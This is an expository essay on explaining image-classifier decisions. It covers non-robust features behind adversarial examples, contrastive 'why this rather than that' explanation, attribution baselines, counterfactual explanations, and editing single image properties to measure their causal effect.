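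Utilities and naturalness can therefore help people choose among descriptions, but only the requirement to specify the property independently rules out the trivial one.

### Features that people cannot see

An independent description can be longer than a single word. The property "red, or blue between 200 and 220 degrees" has no name, but anyone with a colour meter can use that description. A property that people can neither name nor see is a harder case.

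In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers rely heavily on such properties. They defined a feature as any function f that gives each image x a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

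- useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0
- robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but doesn't meet the condition on attacks. For example, a faint pattern that was slightly more common in photographs of cats would help a classifier, but an attacker could add it to a photograph of a dog without anyone noticing.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to training images so that a standard network gave each one a chosen wrong label. They then relabelled the images to match. A photograph might still look like a dog but now have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

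| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The results in the last row are especially striking because, under the fixed rule, every dog might have the label "cat", so a network that learned what dogs look like would give wrong answers on the test. The networks must have learned something in the nearly invisible changes that also predicted the labels of ordinary photographs.

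### What later research found

Later work supports part of this account. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiments and again found that networks could learn from the altered images. But they found that many adversarial examples don't use predictive features of the data. For each attacked network, they trained four others the same way from different random starting points. If an alteration also changed the other networks' answers, they took it to involve a predictive feature. If not, they called it a bug of the attacked network.

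Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images of both kinds of adversarial example. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those designed not to affect other networks went back to the original label. Bugs were common when the attacker could make only very small changes, while larger changes mostly involved predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for adversarial examples with other causes, so this result limits their explanation without refuting it.

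Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They made datasets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in several ways. On one set of small photographs, networks trained with labels on the non-robust images kept 64.5% of the accuracy they had with normal images. With contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same picture, they kept only 7.4%, compared with 77.5% for robust features. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That is a good reason not to treat them as fundamental properties of cats and dogs, but a shortcut can still cause a particular classifier's answer.

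*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an investigator might be able to describe them in ordinary words.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation of adversarial examples, and say that researchers have not agreed on one. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features that overlap with "cat", and together they produce a strong false signal. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect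 of such training, using an indirect measure of superposition. If they are right, many small contributions, rather than a single hidden property, cause the model's answer to some adversarial examples.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two explanations. A small artificial network had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and training on adversarial examples removed exactly the weak ones. However, the strong features were 30 times as large, and the network's training penalised squared errors, so the weak features had little effect on the penalty. The result may therefore depend more on their size than on anything specific to non-robust features in photographs.

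### Can a true explanation cite an invisible property?

An explanation of an AI decision can be true and useful even if it cites a pattern that nobody can see in the image. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they can understand that it causes sunburn, and they can measure it, block it and predict its effects. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is too strong if "meaningful" only means that people can understand the explanation.

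The more serious problem is specifying the pattern independently of the network. If an investigator can describe the pattern only as "whatever makes this network output 'cat'", the explanation is trivial again. The relabelling experiments provide more than this, because separately trained networks learned patterns that predict the labels of ordinary photographs. The patterns are therefore facts about the photographs and not just about one network. The bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified have no such independent support.

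Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for concepts that models have and people lack. They prefer new words to longer descriptions in existing words, which they think would be too cumbersome to use and to combine with other ideas. They also think a new word would discourage people from assuming that a model's concept matches a familiar one. For example, a neuron that responds to something like sentiment may not respond to exactly what people mean by "sentiment".

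A new word doesn't explain anything by itself, because it could be another name for "whatever makes the model give this output". People also have to learn to recognise the property without consulting the model. Hewitt and colleagues cite a case where this worked. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. But Hewitt and colleagues don't expect this to work for everything, and doubt people will ever be able to reason about adversarial examples.

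## How does the answer depend on what the decision is compared with?

Suppose a model answers "yes" only to images that are both red and square, and someone asks why it answered "yes" to a red square. The colour explains why the red square got a "yes" when a green square gets a "no", and the shape explains why it got a "yes" when a red circle gets a "no". Both explanations are true because they answer different questions.

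Philosophers call questions of the form "Why this rather than that?" contrastive, and they call the "that" the contrast, or foil. People often leave the foil unstated, so a correct explanation can seem wrong to someone who had a different foil in mind.

### Emphasis and the difference condition

Fred Dretske argued in the 1970s that stressing a different word can change whether a causal statement is true. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism* (2012), discusses an example from Peter Achinstein. "Socrates's drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death" seems true, but "Socrates's drinking hemlock *at dusk* caused his death" seems false, although he drank only once. Dretske concluded that the two statements are about different causes. Schaffer thinks they are about the same event but compare it with different alternatives. Stressing "hemlock" compares it with drinking something else, such as wine,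 which wouldn't have killed him. Stressing "at dusk" compares it with drinking hemlock at another time, such as dawn, which would also have killed him. In an image, "the *red* square" and "the red *square*" likewise refer to the same pixels but suggest different comparisons.

David Lewis proposed answering a contrastive question by citing a cause of the actual outcome that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. His wish to see good friends doesn't explain the choice, because he had friends at both. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects that Lewis's condition is too easy to meet. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain why he chose Monash. But it would still meet the condition, because it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been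 a cause of his going to Oxford.

Lipton's alternative, the difference condition, requires the explanation to cite a cause of the outcome that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had the disease, but not if Jones had it too.

Lipton acknowledges that two real cases usually differ in many ways, and that a full account would have to cover several differences at once. Two photographs can differ in thousands of ways, so comparing one that a model labels "cat" with one it labels "dog" rarely isolates a cause. Lipton writes that the ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself, with and without the disease. Doctors can't do that, so they look for someone similar. An investigator studying a model, however, can edit one photograph and run the model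 on both versions.

### Two places for a contrast

In the red square example, the foils were alternatives to the cause. Hitchcock's *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996) covers contrast in both causal statements and why-questions, which he complains philosophers had studied almost entirely separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes his example of Jane, who smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking makes cancer more likely than not smoking does, but less likely than heavy smoking does. Hitchcock concludes that moderate smoking has no effect on cancer, good or bad, until someone specifies the alternative.

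The same goes for the system described earlier that answers "yes" to most red squares, half of orange ones and few green ones. Making a square orange rather than green raises the probability of a "yes", while making it orange rather than red lowers it. Whether orange counts for or against a "yes" therefore depends on which colour it is compared with.

The answer also depends on what the outcome is compared with. In Schaffer's example, a railway switch has three settings: "broken" sends a train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to "local". Setting it to "local" rather than "broken" caused the passengers to arrive rather than crash. Setting it to "local" rather than "express" caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly, but it didn't cause them to arrive, because they would have arrived anyway.

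Schaffer therefore holds that causation relates four things: *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**, where *c* and *e* are the actual cause and effect and the starred letters are their alternatives. According to the Encyclopedia, if causes need a contrast, effects need one too, because the same event can be both. In a row of dominoes, the second domino's fall is an effect of the first's and a cause of the third's.

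When a model answers only "yes" or "no", the alternative decision is obvious, and only the alternative input has to be chosen. An input that differs from the original in one property is more informative than one that differs in two. For example, the model that requires red and square and the model that requires red or square both answer "yes" to a red square and "no" to a green circle, so comparing those two inputs doesn't distinguish the models.

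A contrast can also be vague. "Red rather than some other colour" covers many alternatives, and Robert Northcott argues in *Causation and contrast classes* that causation is well defined only when all or none of those colours are suitably related to the alternative outcomes. The model described earlier labels animals with very dark or very pale fur "cat" and those with mid-brown fur "dog". The question of whether black fur "rather than another colour" made it answer "cat" has no single answer, because mid-brown fur would have changed the label and white fur would not.

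### Do contrastive questions need a theory of their own?

David-Hillel Ruben argued in 1987 that ordinary theories of explanation can already handle contrasts, and Dennis Temple defended a similar view a year later. If "P rather than Q" means only "P and not Q", explaining it requires no new theory. When P and Q can't both happen, explaining why P happened also explains why Q didn't.

Lipton rejects this because the same cause can explain an outcome relative to one foil and not another. If Johnson won a race after taking steroids, the drugs may explain why he won rather than Christie, who took none, but not why he won rather than Williams, who also took them. Only one person can win, so on Temple's account anything that explains Johnson's victory should explain both contrasts. The account also fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness didn't protect Jones.

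Gijsbers distinguishes contrasts between alternatives that exclude each other, such as "ill rather than healthy", from contrasts between pairs like Smith and Jones. He thinks defenders of ordinary explanation can resist the standard examples, and that the two sides can be reconciled.

Other philosophers accept that context matters but hold that it affects only what is appropriate to say. On this view, it is simply true that setting the switch to "local" caused the passengers to arrive, though saying so would be odd if the only other option was "express". Schaffer replies that nobody has worked out this explanation in detail. Supporters of the two-place view can also argue that Jane's smoking caused her cancer because she wouldn't have developed it if she hadn't smoked. But this counterfactual test assumes that she would otherwise have smoked nothing, which is already a choice of contrast.

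Ruben is right that contrasts add no new facts about an AI model, because anyone with a complete table of the model's answers can work out the answer to every contrastive question about it. But turning that table into a short explanation still requires contrasts. For the model that needs red and square, "It answered 'yes' because of the colour" is a good answer if the foil is a green square and a bad one if it is a red circle. Schaffer admits that there is no obvious general way to recover both contrasts from the context of a conversation, so it is safer to state them.

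### Crow rather than magpie

When a model has more than two classes, comparing its answer with a specific alternative helps to choose among the properties that a heatmap covers. Suppose a model labels a photograph "crow" and the heatmap highlights the whole bird. The heatmap doesn't show which of the bird's properties mattered, such as its all-black plumage, stout beak or size. If the question is why the model answered "crow" rather than "magpie", the natural candidate is the lack of white patches, because magpies have them and crows don't. The black head is a poor candidate because magpies have black heads too. If the alternative is "raven", the beak and the shape of the tail are better candidates, and if it is "blackbird", size is a better one.

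These are differences between the birds, but the model may use other differences between the photographs. If most of the magpies in its training photographs stood on lawns, it may have labeled this bird "crow" because there was no grass. A foil reduces the number of properties worth testing, but someone still has to test them by editing the photograph to give the crow white patches or put it on a lawn, then checking whether the label changes.

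Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, use an example from Tim Miller in which the number of properties that matter depends on the foil. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it has three wings wouldn't change their mind, since it could have lost one, but learning that it has two might make them think it is a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. The wings alone therefore explain why they think it is a bee rather than a fly, but explaining why they think it is a bee rather than a spider takes both the wings and the legs. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask whether the belief depends on the legs, the wings or weakly on both. A method that gives each feature a single weight must give the same answer for every foil.

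### Baselines are contrasts

Attribution methods compare an input with a baseline, which acts as an unstated contrast. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) make the strong claim that integrated gradients can explain an input only relative to a reference point.

A small example shows how much the answer depends on the reference point. Let r be how red a shape is and s how square it is, both from 0 to 1, and let the model output their product, F(r, s) = r × s. The output is 1 for a red square (1, 1) and 0 if either property is completely absent.

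Take a green circle (0, 0) as the baseline. On the straight line from there to the red square, both properties equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for redness is s, which equals α, so redness gets a score of:

(1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ α dα = ½

Squareness also gets ½. Now take a green square (0, 1) as the baseline. The shape is already square, so s equals 1 all along the line, and the score for redness is:

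(1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 1 dα = 1

Squareness gets 0, because it doesn't differ between the baseline and the input. With a red circle as the baseline, the scores are reversed:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Red's score | Square's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green circle | Why "yes", unlike a green circle? | ½ | ½ |
| Green square | Why "yes", unlike a green square? | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | Why "yes", unlike a red circle? | 0 | 1 |

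SHAP gives the same scores for these baselines. It often uses a set of reference examples instead of one, filling in the missing features from each example in turn and averaging the results. With nine green squares and one red circle as the references, red scores 0.9 and square 0.1. With nine red circles and one green square, red scores 0.1 and square 0.9. The model and the input are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because the mix of comparisons has changed.

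SHAP could not distinguish the model that needs both red and square from the model that needs either one earlier, but a baseline that differs in one property can. With a green square as the baseline, red scores 1 in the model that needs both. It scores 0 in the model that needs either, because that model already outputs "yes" for a green square. With such a baseline, however, the method does little more than change the colour and run the model again.

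The black baseline that people often use for photographs is an especially bad contrast for a crow. A pure black pixel doesn't differ from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives black feathers a score of zero even if their blackness is the reason for the label. A white baseline could give them a high score.

The user chooses the baseline for integrated gradients, but once it is fixed, the score has one correct value. Mattioli and colleagues place the method in a "postmodern" paradigm, partly because it relies on comparisons, but that label makes the scores sound more subjective than they are.

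### Methods that ask for a foil

A heatmap for "crow" normally explains the score for "crow" alone, which includes everything that makes an image look like a crow, a magpie or any other black-headed bird. One remedy is to explain the difference between two scores. In most classifiers, the last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by a separate set of weights for each class. Suppose that two of these numbers, each equal to 1 for this photograph, stand for a black head and a black belly:

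| Internal number | Weight for "crow" | Weight for "magpie" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black head | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Black belly | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The head contributes most to the "crow" score but nothing to the model's preference for "crow" over "magpie". Similarly, Lewis's friends don't explain why he chose one university over the other, because he had friends at both.

In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues based a method for language classifiers on this idea. If h is the list of internal numbers and u is the list of differences between the two classes' weights, the method replaces h with its projection onto u:

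h′ = (h · u / u · u) u

In the example, h is (1, 1) and u is (0, 4), so h′ is (0, 1). The projection removes the head and keeps the belly. The scores change from 5 and 1 to 2 and −2, but the difference between them is still 4. An investigator can then remove a word or a concept and measure how the balance between the two classes shifts. Jacovi and colleagues used this method on two text-classification benchmarks to find out which label a feature supported and against which alternative.

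Projection accounts for which other decision the actual one is compared with, but not for what the input is compared with. The effect of removing a word still depends on what, if anything, replaces it. The internal numbers in a real network also rarely come with names such as "black belly", so it takes further work to find out what the remaining direction represents.

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, use logic instead. Their framework takes a classifier written as rules about yes/no properties, together with an input, its actual class and a foil. It looks for three statements:

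- a reason specific to the actual class;
- a reason specific to the foil;
- a shared context that holds in both cases.

Together, the first reason and the context must be true of the input and guarantee the actual class. The second reason and the same context must guarantee the foil. The method picks the shortest combination that meets these conditions and breaks ties by choosing the one with the longest shared context.

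In one example, a classifier labels any bird with a beak pouch "pelican". It labels a bird "seagull" if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The input is a large bird with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. One version of the framework looks for the smallest change. Its explanation is that the bird has a pouch and is large, and that it would be labelled "seagull" if it were small and had no pouch. Another version looks for the shortest reasons. It gives only the pouch as the reason for "pelican", but for "seagull" it gives the lack of a pouch, small size and a grey wing, although this bird's white body and webbed feet would have made the grey wing unnecessary.

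So a property can separate an input from the foil without being a reason for the actual label. The bird's size didn't contribute to the label "pelican", because this classifier also labels a small bird with a pouch a pelican. Size matters only because a large bird without a pouch wouldn't be labeled a seagull.

Geibinger and colleagues tested the framework on small decision trees for classifying irises, wines and types of glass. For one iris, the computed explanation for "versicolor" rather than "virginica" was that its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide. The researchers write that longer petals would have changed the label, but by their own formulas longer petals would have left it versicolor, and only wider ones would have made it virginica. An advantage of explicit rules is that anyone can check an explanation against them and find such a slip.

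The framework is hard to extend to image networks because it needs a list of named properties to start with. Geibinger and colleagues also prove that its main computational problems belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems.

### What one counterfactual leaves out

A more common approach is to give people a counterfactual instance, which is a single altered input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives the example of Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000. A bank's model rejects his loan application but would have accepted it if his income had been $35,000. Methods for finding such instances usually look for the smallest change that reverses the decision, often with further conditions, such as changing few features and not lowering a person's age.

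White and d'Avila Garcez object that this explains very little of how the model treats Mr Jones. The model may have ignored his income until it reached $35,000, or $34,000 may have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual doesn't show how important income is compared with other features, how the output changes as income rises, or how income interacts with education.

The example of the coloured shapes supports their case. If a green square would have got a "no", then colour made a difference to the red square's "yes". But this doesn't show whether the model responds to red alone or needs both red and square. The model's answer to a second counterfactual, a red circle, would settle that.

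Following Woodward's theory of explanation, White and d'Avila Garcez argue that a counterfactual needs to be supported by an equation that at least approximately describes the model near the input. Their method, CLEAR, fits this equation by running the model on many altered inputs, then checks the equation against counterfactuals. In one example, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to "married" raised this to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports this gap of 0.04 so that users can see how far to trust the equation.

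This is better evidence about the model's rule than one counterfactual. But a true counterfactual can still answer the question someone is asking. Mr Jones may only want to know why the bank rejected him rather than an otherwise identical applicant with $35,000, and the answer is his income. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that their equations may be too complex for many users, and suggest giving bank customers less detail than data scientists get. An equation also explains a decision only in terms of the variables it contains, so an equation about pixels would not show whether colour or shape mattered.

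### One decision, many counterfactuals

Mattioli and colleagues point out that any decision has arbitrarily many counterfactuals, and ask what makes one a better explanation than another. The usual answer is that the best one is closest to the original input, but which one is closest depends on the distance measure. A green square and a red circle each differ from a red square in one property. Measured in pixels, changing the square's shape to a circle is a much smaller change than changing its color, but that is no reason to think the shape mattered more to the decision.

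Having several true answers becomes a problem when one party chooses which to disclose instead of making them all available. For example, a hiring program might reject a woman with three years of experience when it would have accepted her with five years, and would also have accepted a man with three. The company could truthfully tell her that she needed two more years of experience and leave out the discrimination. Mattioli and colleagues mention a related risk, "fairwashing", in which a simplified explanation makes a model seem fairer than it is.

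Requiring the closest counterfactual wouldn't prevent this, because the company could choose a measure on which two years of experience is a smaller change than sex. Many methods would also exclude the comparison with a man because an applicant can't act on it. That makes sense for advice about what to do next, but not for finding out why the program rejected her. Mittelstadt and colleagues call for interactive explanations that make decisions easier to contest. With such a system, the applicant could choose the comparison herself and ask how the program would have treated a man with the same record.

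## How can one property be changed while the rest stays fixed?

An investigator can change the sex listed on a woman's job application and rerun the hiring program to see how it would have treated a man with the same record. A photograph has no separate entry for colour, shape or texture, because these properties share the same pixels. To change only one of these properties, the investigator has to draw a new image, photograph the object again under different conditions, or edit the picture.

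### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such changes should measure. For a concept C and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's score for image I, and E is the average over images. The expression do(C = 1) means adding the concept to every image and changing nothing else, while do(C = 0) means removing it from every image. Statisticians call the same quantity an average treatment effect.

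Without the two "do" terms, the formula only compares images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, each either red or green. 60% of the horizontal bars are red, compared with 40% of the vertical bars. A classifier that identifies orientation perfectly and ignores color will answer "horizontal" for 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones. The difference is 0.2, even though changing a bar's color would never change the answer.

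Goyal and colleagues trained networks on bars like these. They could calculate the true effect of colour by redrawing each bar in the other colour. They compared it with the plain difference and with TCAV, a method that looks for concepts in a network's internals:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
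| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, colour has no effect, but the two correlational measures show one. In the other rows, the network does use colour, but both measures overestimate how much.

The causal concept effect is an average, so it may not describe any single decision. For example, if half of the images are squares and half are circles, the effect of red is ½ both for the model that answers "yes" only to red squares and for the model that answers "yes" to anything red or square. Yet changing the colour affects the first model's answer only for squares and the second model's only for circles. Finding out whether colour mattered for a particular red square requires changing the colour of that square.

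For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to generate images with or without a chosen concept. When the network generated both images of each pair from scratch, the estimated effects were close to the true ones. For the last row of the table, the estimate was 0.59 and the true effect was 0.58. When the network instead regenerated an existing image with the other colour, the estimate was only 0.30. An investigator needs this second procedure to explain a decision about a particular photograph, and it wasn't good enough in 2019.

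### Editing fur colour step by step

Image editors that follow written instructions have since made this easier. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler used such an editor to test whether fur colour determined a classifier's answer for individual cats and dogs.

They first asked a vision-language model whether the animal in each photograph had dark fur, and sorted the photographs by its answers. They then trained three classifiers of the same design. One learned from all the photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs only, and one from light cats and dark dogs only. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), gives their accuracy on new photographs:

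| Training photographs | All test photographs | Dark cats, light dogs | Light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (unbiased) | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% |

Both biased classifiers clearly rely on fur colour in general, because each did worse than guessing when the link between colour and animal was reversed. They had only about half as many training photographs, but that can't explain results worse than guessing.

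To study one photograph, Penzel and Denzler gave the editor an instruction such as "change the fur color to black" and gradually raised a setting that controls how strongly it follows the instruction. This produced a series of images in which a light-furred dog slowly turned dark. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the change in the classifier's output per step:

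E[|∇F|] = (1/n) × Σ |∇F(Iₓ)|

Here n is the number of images in the series, Iₓ is the image in which the property has the value x, and ∇F is the slope of the output, estimated from neighbouring images. If the series has only two images, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs, which is the absolute value of the causal concept effect for one image.

A longer series can reveal effects that a comparison of two images would miss. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier and a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. Suppose the output for "old" goes 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, because white hair is fashionable among the young. The first and last outputs are equal, so comparing only those suggests that hair colour has no effect. The slopes across the series are 0.4, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.4, and the average of their absolute values gives a score of 0.32.

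Random variation in the output also raises the score. Penzel and Denzler therefore used a permutation test, in which they shuffled the outputs 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time. They called a result significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled orders scored at least as high as the real order.

These are the results for one light-furred dog:

| Classifier | Fur colour score | Answer changed? | Background score | Answer changed? |
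|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Trained on dark cats | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Trained on dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

For all three classifiers, fur colour mattered far more than background brightness. But the fur colour scores hardly separate the biased classifiers from the unbiased one, whose score for "cat" also rose as the dog's fur darkened. The biased and unbiased classifiers differ in whether their answer changed. The fur colour score also doesn't show direction, so it is almost the same for the two biased classifiers, although darkening the fur pushed one towards "cat" and the other towards "dog".

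All six results were significant, including the tiny background score of 0.00006. Passing the permutation test therefore means only that the output changes systematically with the edit, and the effect may still be negligible.

The classifiers' scores differed more clearly when averaged over many photographs. When Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set, the average score was 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs.

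They also made LIME maps of the original dog image. For the biased classifiers, the highlighted areas were consistent with a decision based on fur colour, but the maps did not clearly differ from the unbiased classifier's. Many of the attribution methods they tried highlighted the dog's head, which does not show whether its shape, ears or colour mattered. Comparing maps from before and after the edit helped, because the regions that had counted towards one animal now counted towards the other.

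A further test used each method to predict whether an edit would change a classifier's answer. For the attribution methods, the prediction depended on how much the heatmap changed. The property score was right 84.3% and 82.2% of the time for the two biased classifiers, while the best of six attribution methods reached 67.7% and 67.1%. The comparison favored the property score, because it is calculated from the classifier's outputs on the edited images, and those outputs also determine the correct prediction. The results still show that a change in the heatmap is a poor sign that the answer has changed.

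### Skin patches, grey hair and toy animals

Penzel and Denzler then turned to skin-cancer classifiers. In a public archive of skin images, colourful patches tend to appear in pictures of harmless moles. They trained four kinds of network on images in which half of the harmless moles came with such patches, and again on images without any. They then added patches to pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, making them gradually less transparent:

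| Network | Score when trained without patches | Score when trained with patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

For the ResNet18 trained with patches, the average answer changed from "melanoma" to "harmless". A clinic would want to know this, but the test doesn't fully show which property caused the change, because a patch adds both a colour and an outline. Adding a grey patch of the same shape would show whether the colour was necessary.

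How much a property matters can also change during training while the answer stays the same. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to tell young faces from old ones. After each pass through the training data, they edited one young person's hair towards grey. In one type of network, the effect of hair colour rose and fell repeatedly, even late in training, although the network classified the unedited face correctly every time.

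Their last experiment changed only orientation, using unedited photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. They compared the photographs with written descriptions using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The photographs matched the correct animal best when taken from the side and worst from the front or back.

### Artificial animals with overlapping properties

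For *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues wrote Two4Two, a program that draws abstract animals out of eight blocks and can change each property separately. One kind, Peeky, has a pair of legs moved inwards, and the other, Stretchy, has them moved outwards. For a few animals, the legs are in between and don't show which kind the animal is.

The researchers made colour a useful clue in exactly those cases, with Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. They linked the blocks' shape, which ranged from cubes to spheres, to the legs only where the legs already made the answer clear. The background colour had no link to the animal. They made colour and shape overlap so that the dataset would be hard for heatmaps, which score places rather than properties.

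Sixt and colleagues trained a network on these images, then changed one property at a time:

| Property changed | How often the answer changed | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

R² measures how well a straight line predicts the change in score from the change in the property. Changing the background moved the score almost as much as changing the shape, but in no consistent direction. A signed average such as the causal concept effect would therefore be near zero for the background, while a measure of size alone would rank it close to shape. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant. That is reasonable if the question is what the network learned, but the background did determine the decision for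 a few images.

### Do people find the right property?

The researchers then asked 240 people which of five properties were relevant to the network, and analysed 192 sets of answers. Each participant saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's score. The second showed counterfactuals, in which an image gradually changed to raise or lower the score. The third highlighted regions that the network represented in similar ways, called concepts. These are the percentages of correct answers:

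| Display | All five properties | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid, and the concepts were worse than guessing. One participant wrote that the highlight on an animal "could be because of color, shape or rotation", the same ambiguity that heatmaps have.

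Counterfactuals helped people notice colour but misled some about the background, which shifted slightly in the images. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the shift, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

Later studies give little reason to expect that people will find a property they don't already suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested heatmaps, concept scores and rankings of training examples with 200 people, only some of whom knew that the model might use misleading signals, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. In a study of 1,150 people in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative heatmaps made participants worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no heatmaps did. *NoMatterXAI* (2024) had a better result with text. People who saw the effects of changing only gender words ranked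 models by bias better than chance, but the researchers had already chosen gender as the property to test.

### When an edit changes several properties

Properties that usually occur together are hard to edit separately. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that changed a person's hair colour, gender and makeup in a single edit. If the classifier's answer changes too, any of the three could be the cause.

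Penzel and Denzler had similar trouble with backgrounds. They prompted the editor to change the background and keep the fur the same, but in one case it mainly changed the animal, and in another it replaced the animal. They switched to a simple program that changes the brightness of pixels near the image's edges, though even this can affect the animal.

One way to check an image edit is to look at where the pixels changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the target region and little outside it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) rejects an edit if more than 20% of the pixels changed or if less than half of the change falls on the target object. In one dataset, 2,841 of 8,000 candidates passed its filters. In a manual audit of 141 examples,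 about 12% still had a faulty edit or description.

Such checks, like heatmaps, can't distinguish between properties in the same part of an image. An edit that blackens a dog's fur and also smooths its texture stays inside the dog's outline, so it passes. Catching it requires checking the properties themselves. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images, uses a classifier for several attributes to confirm that only the intended one changes. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure each property of their animals, and it detected the small shifts in background. For edited faces, *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses guidelines covering ten attributes to judge whether the right ones changed. All three checks can miss changes in properties they don't cover.

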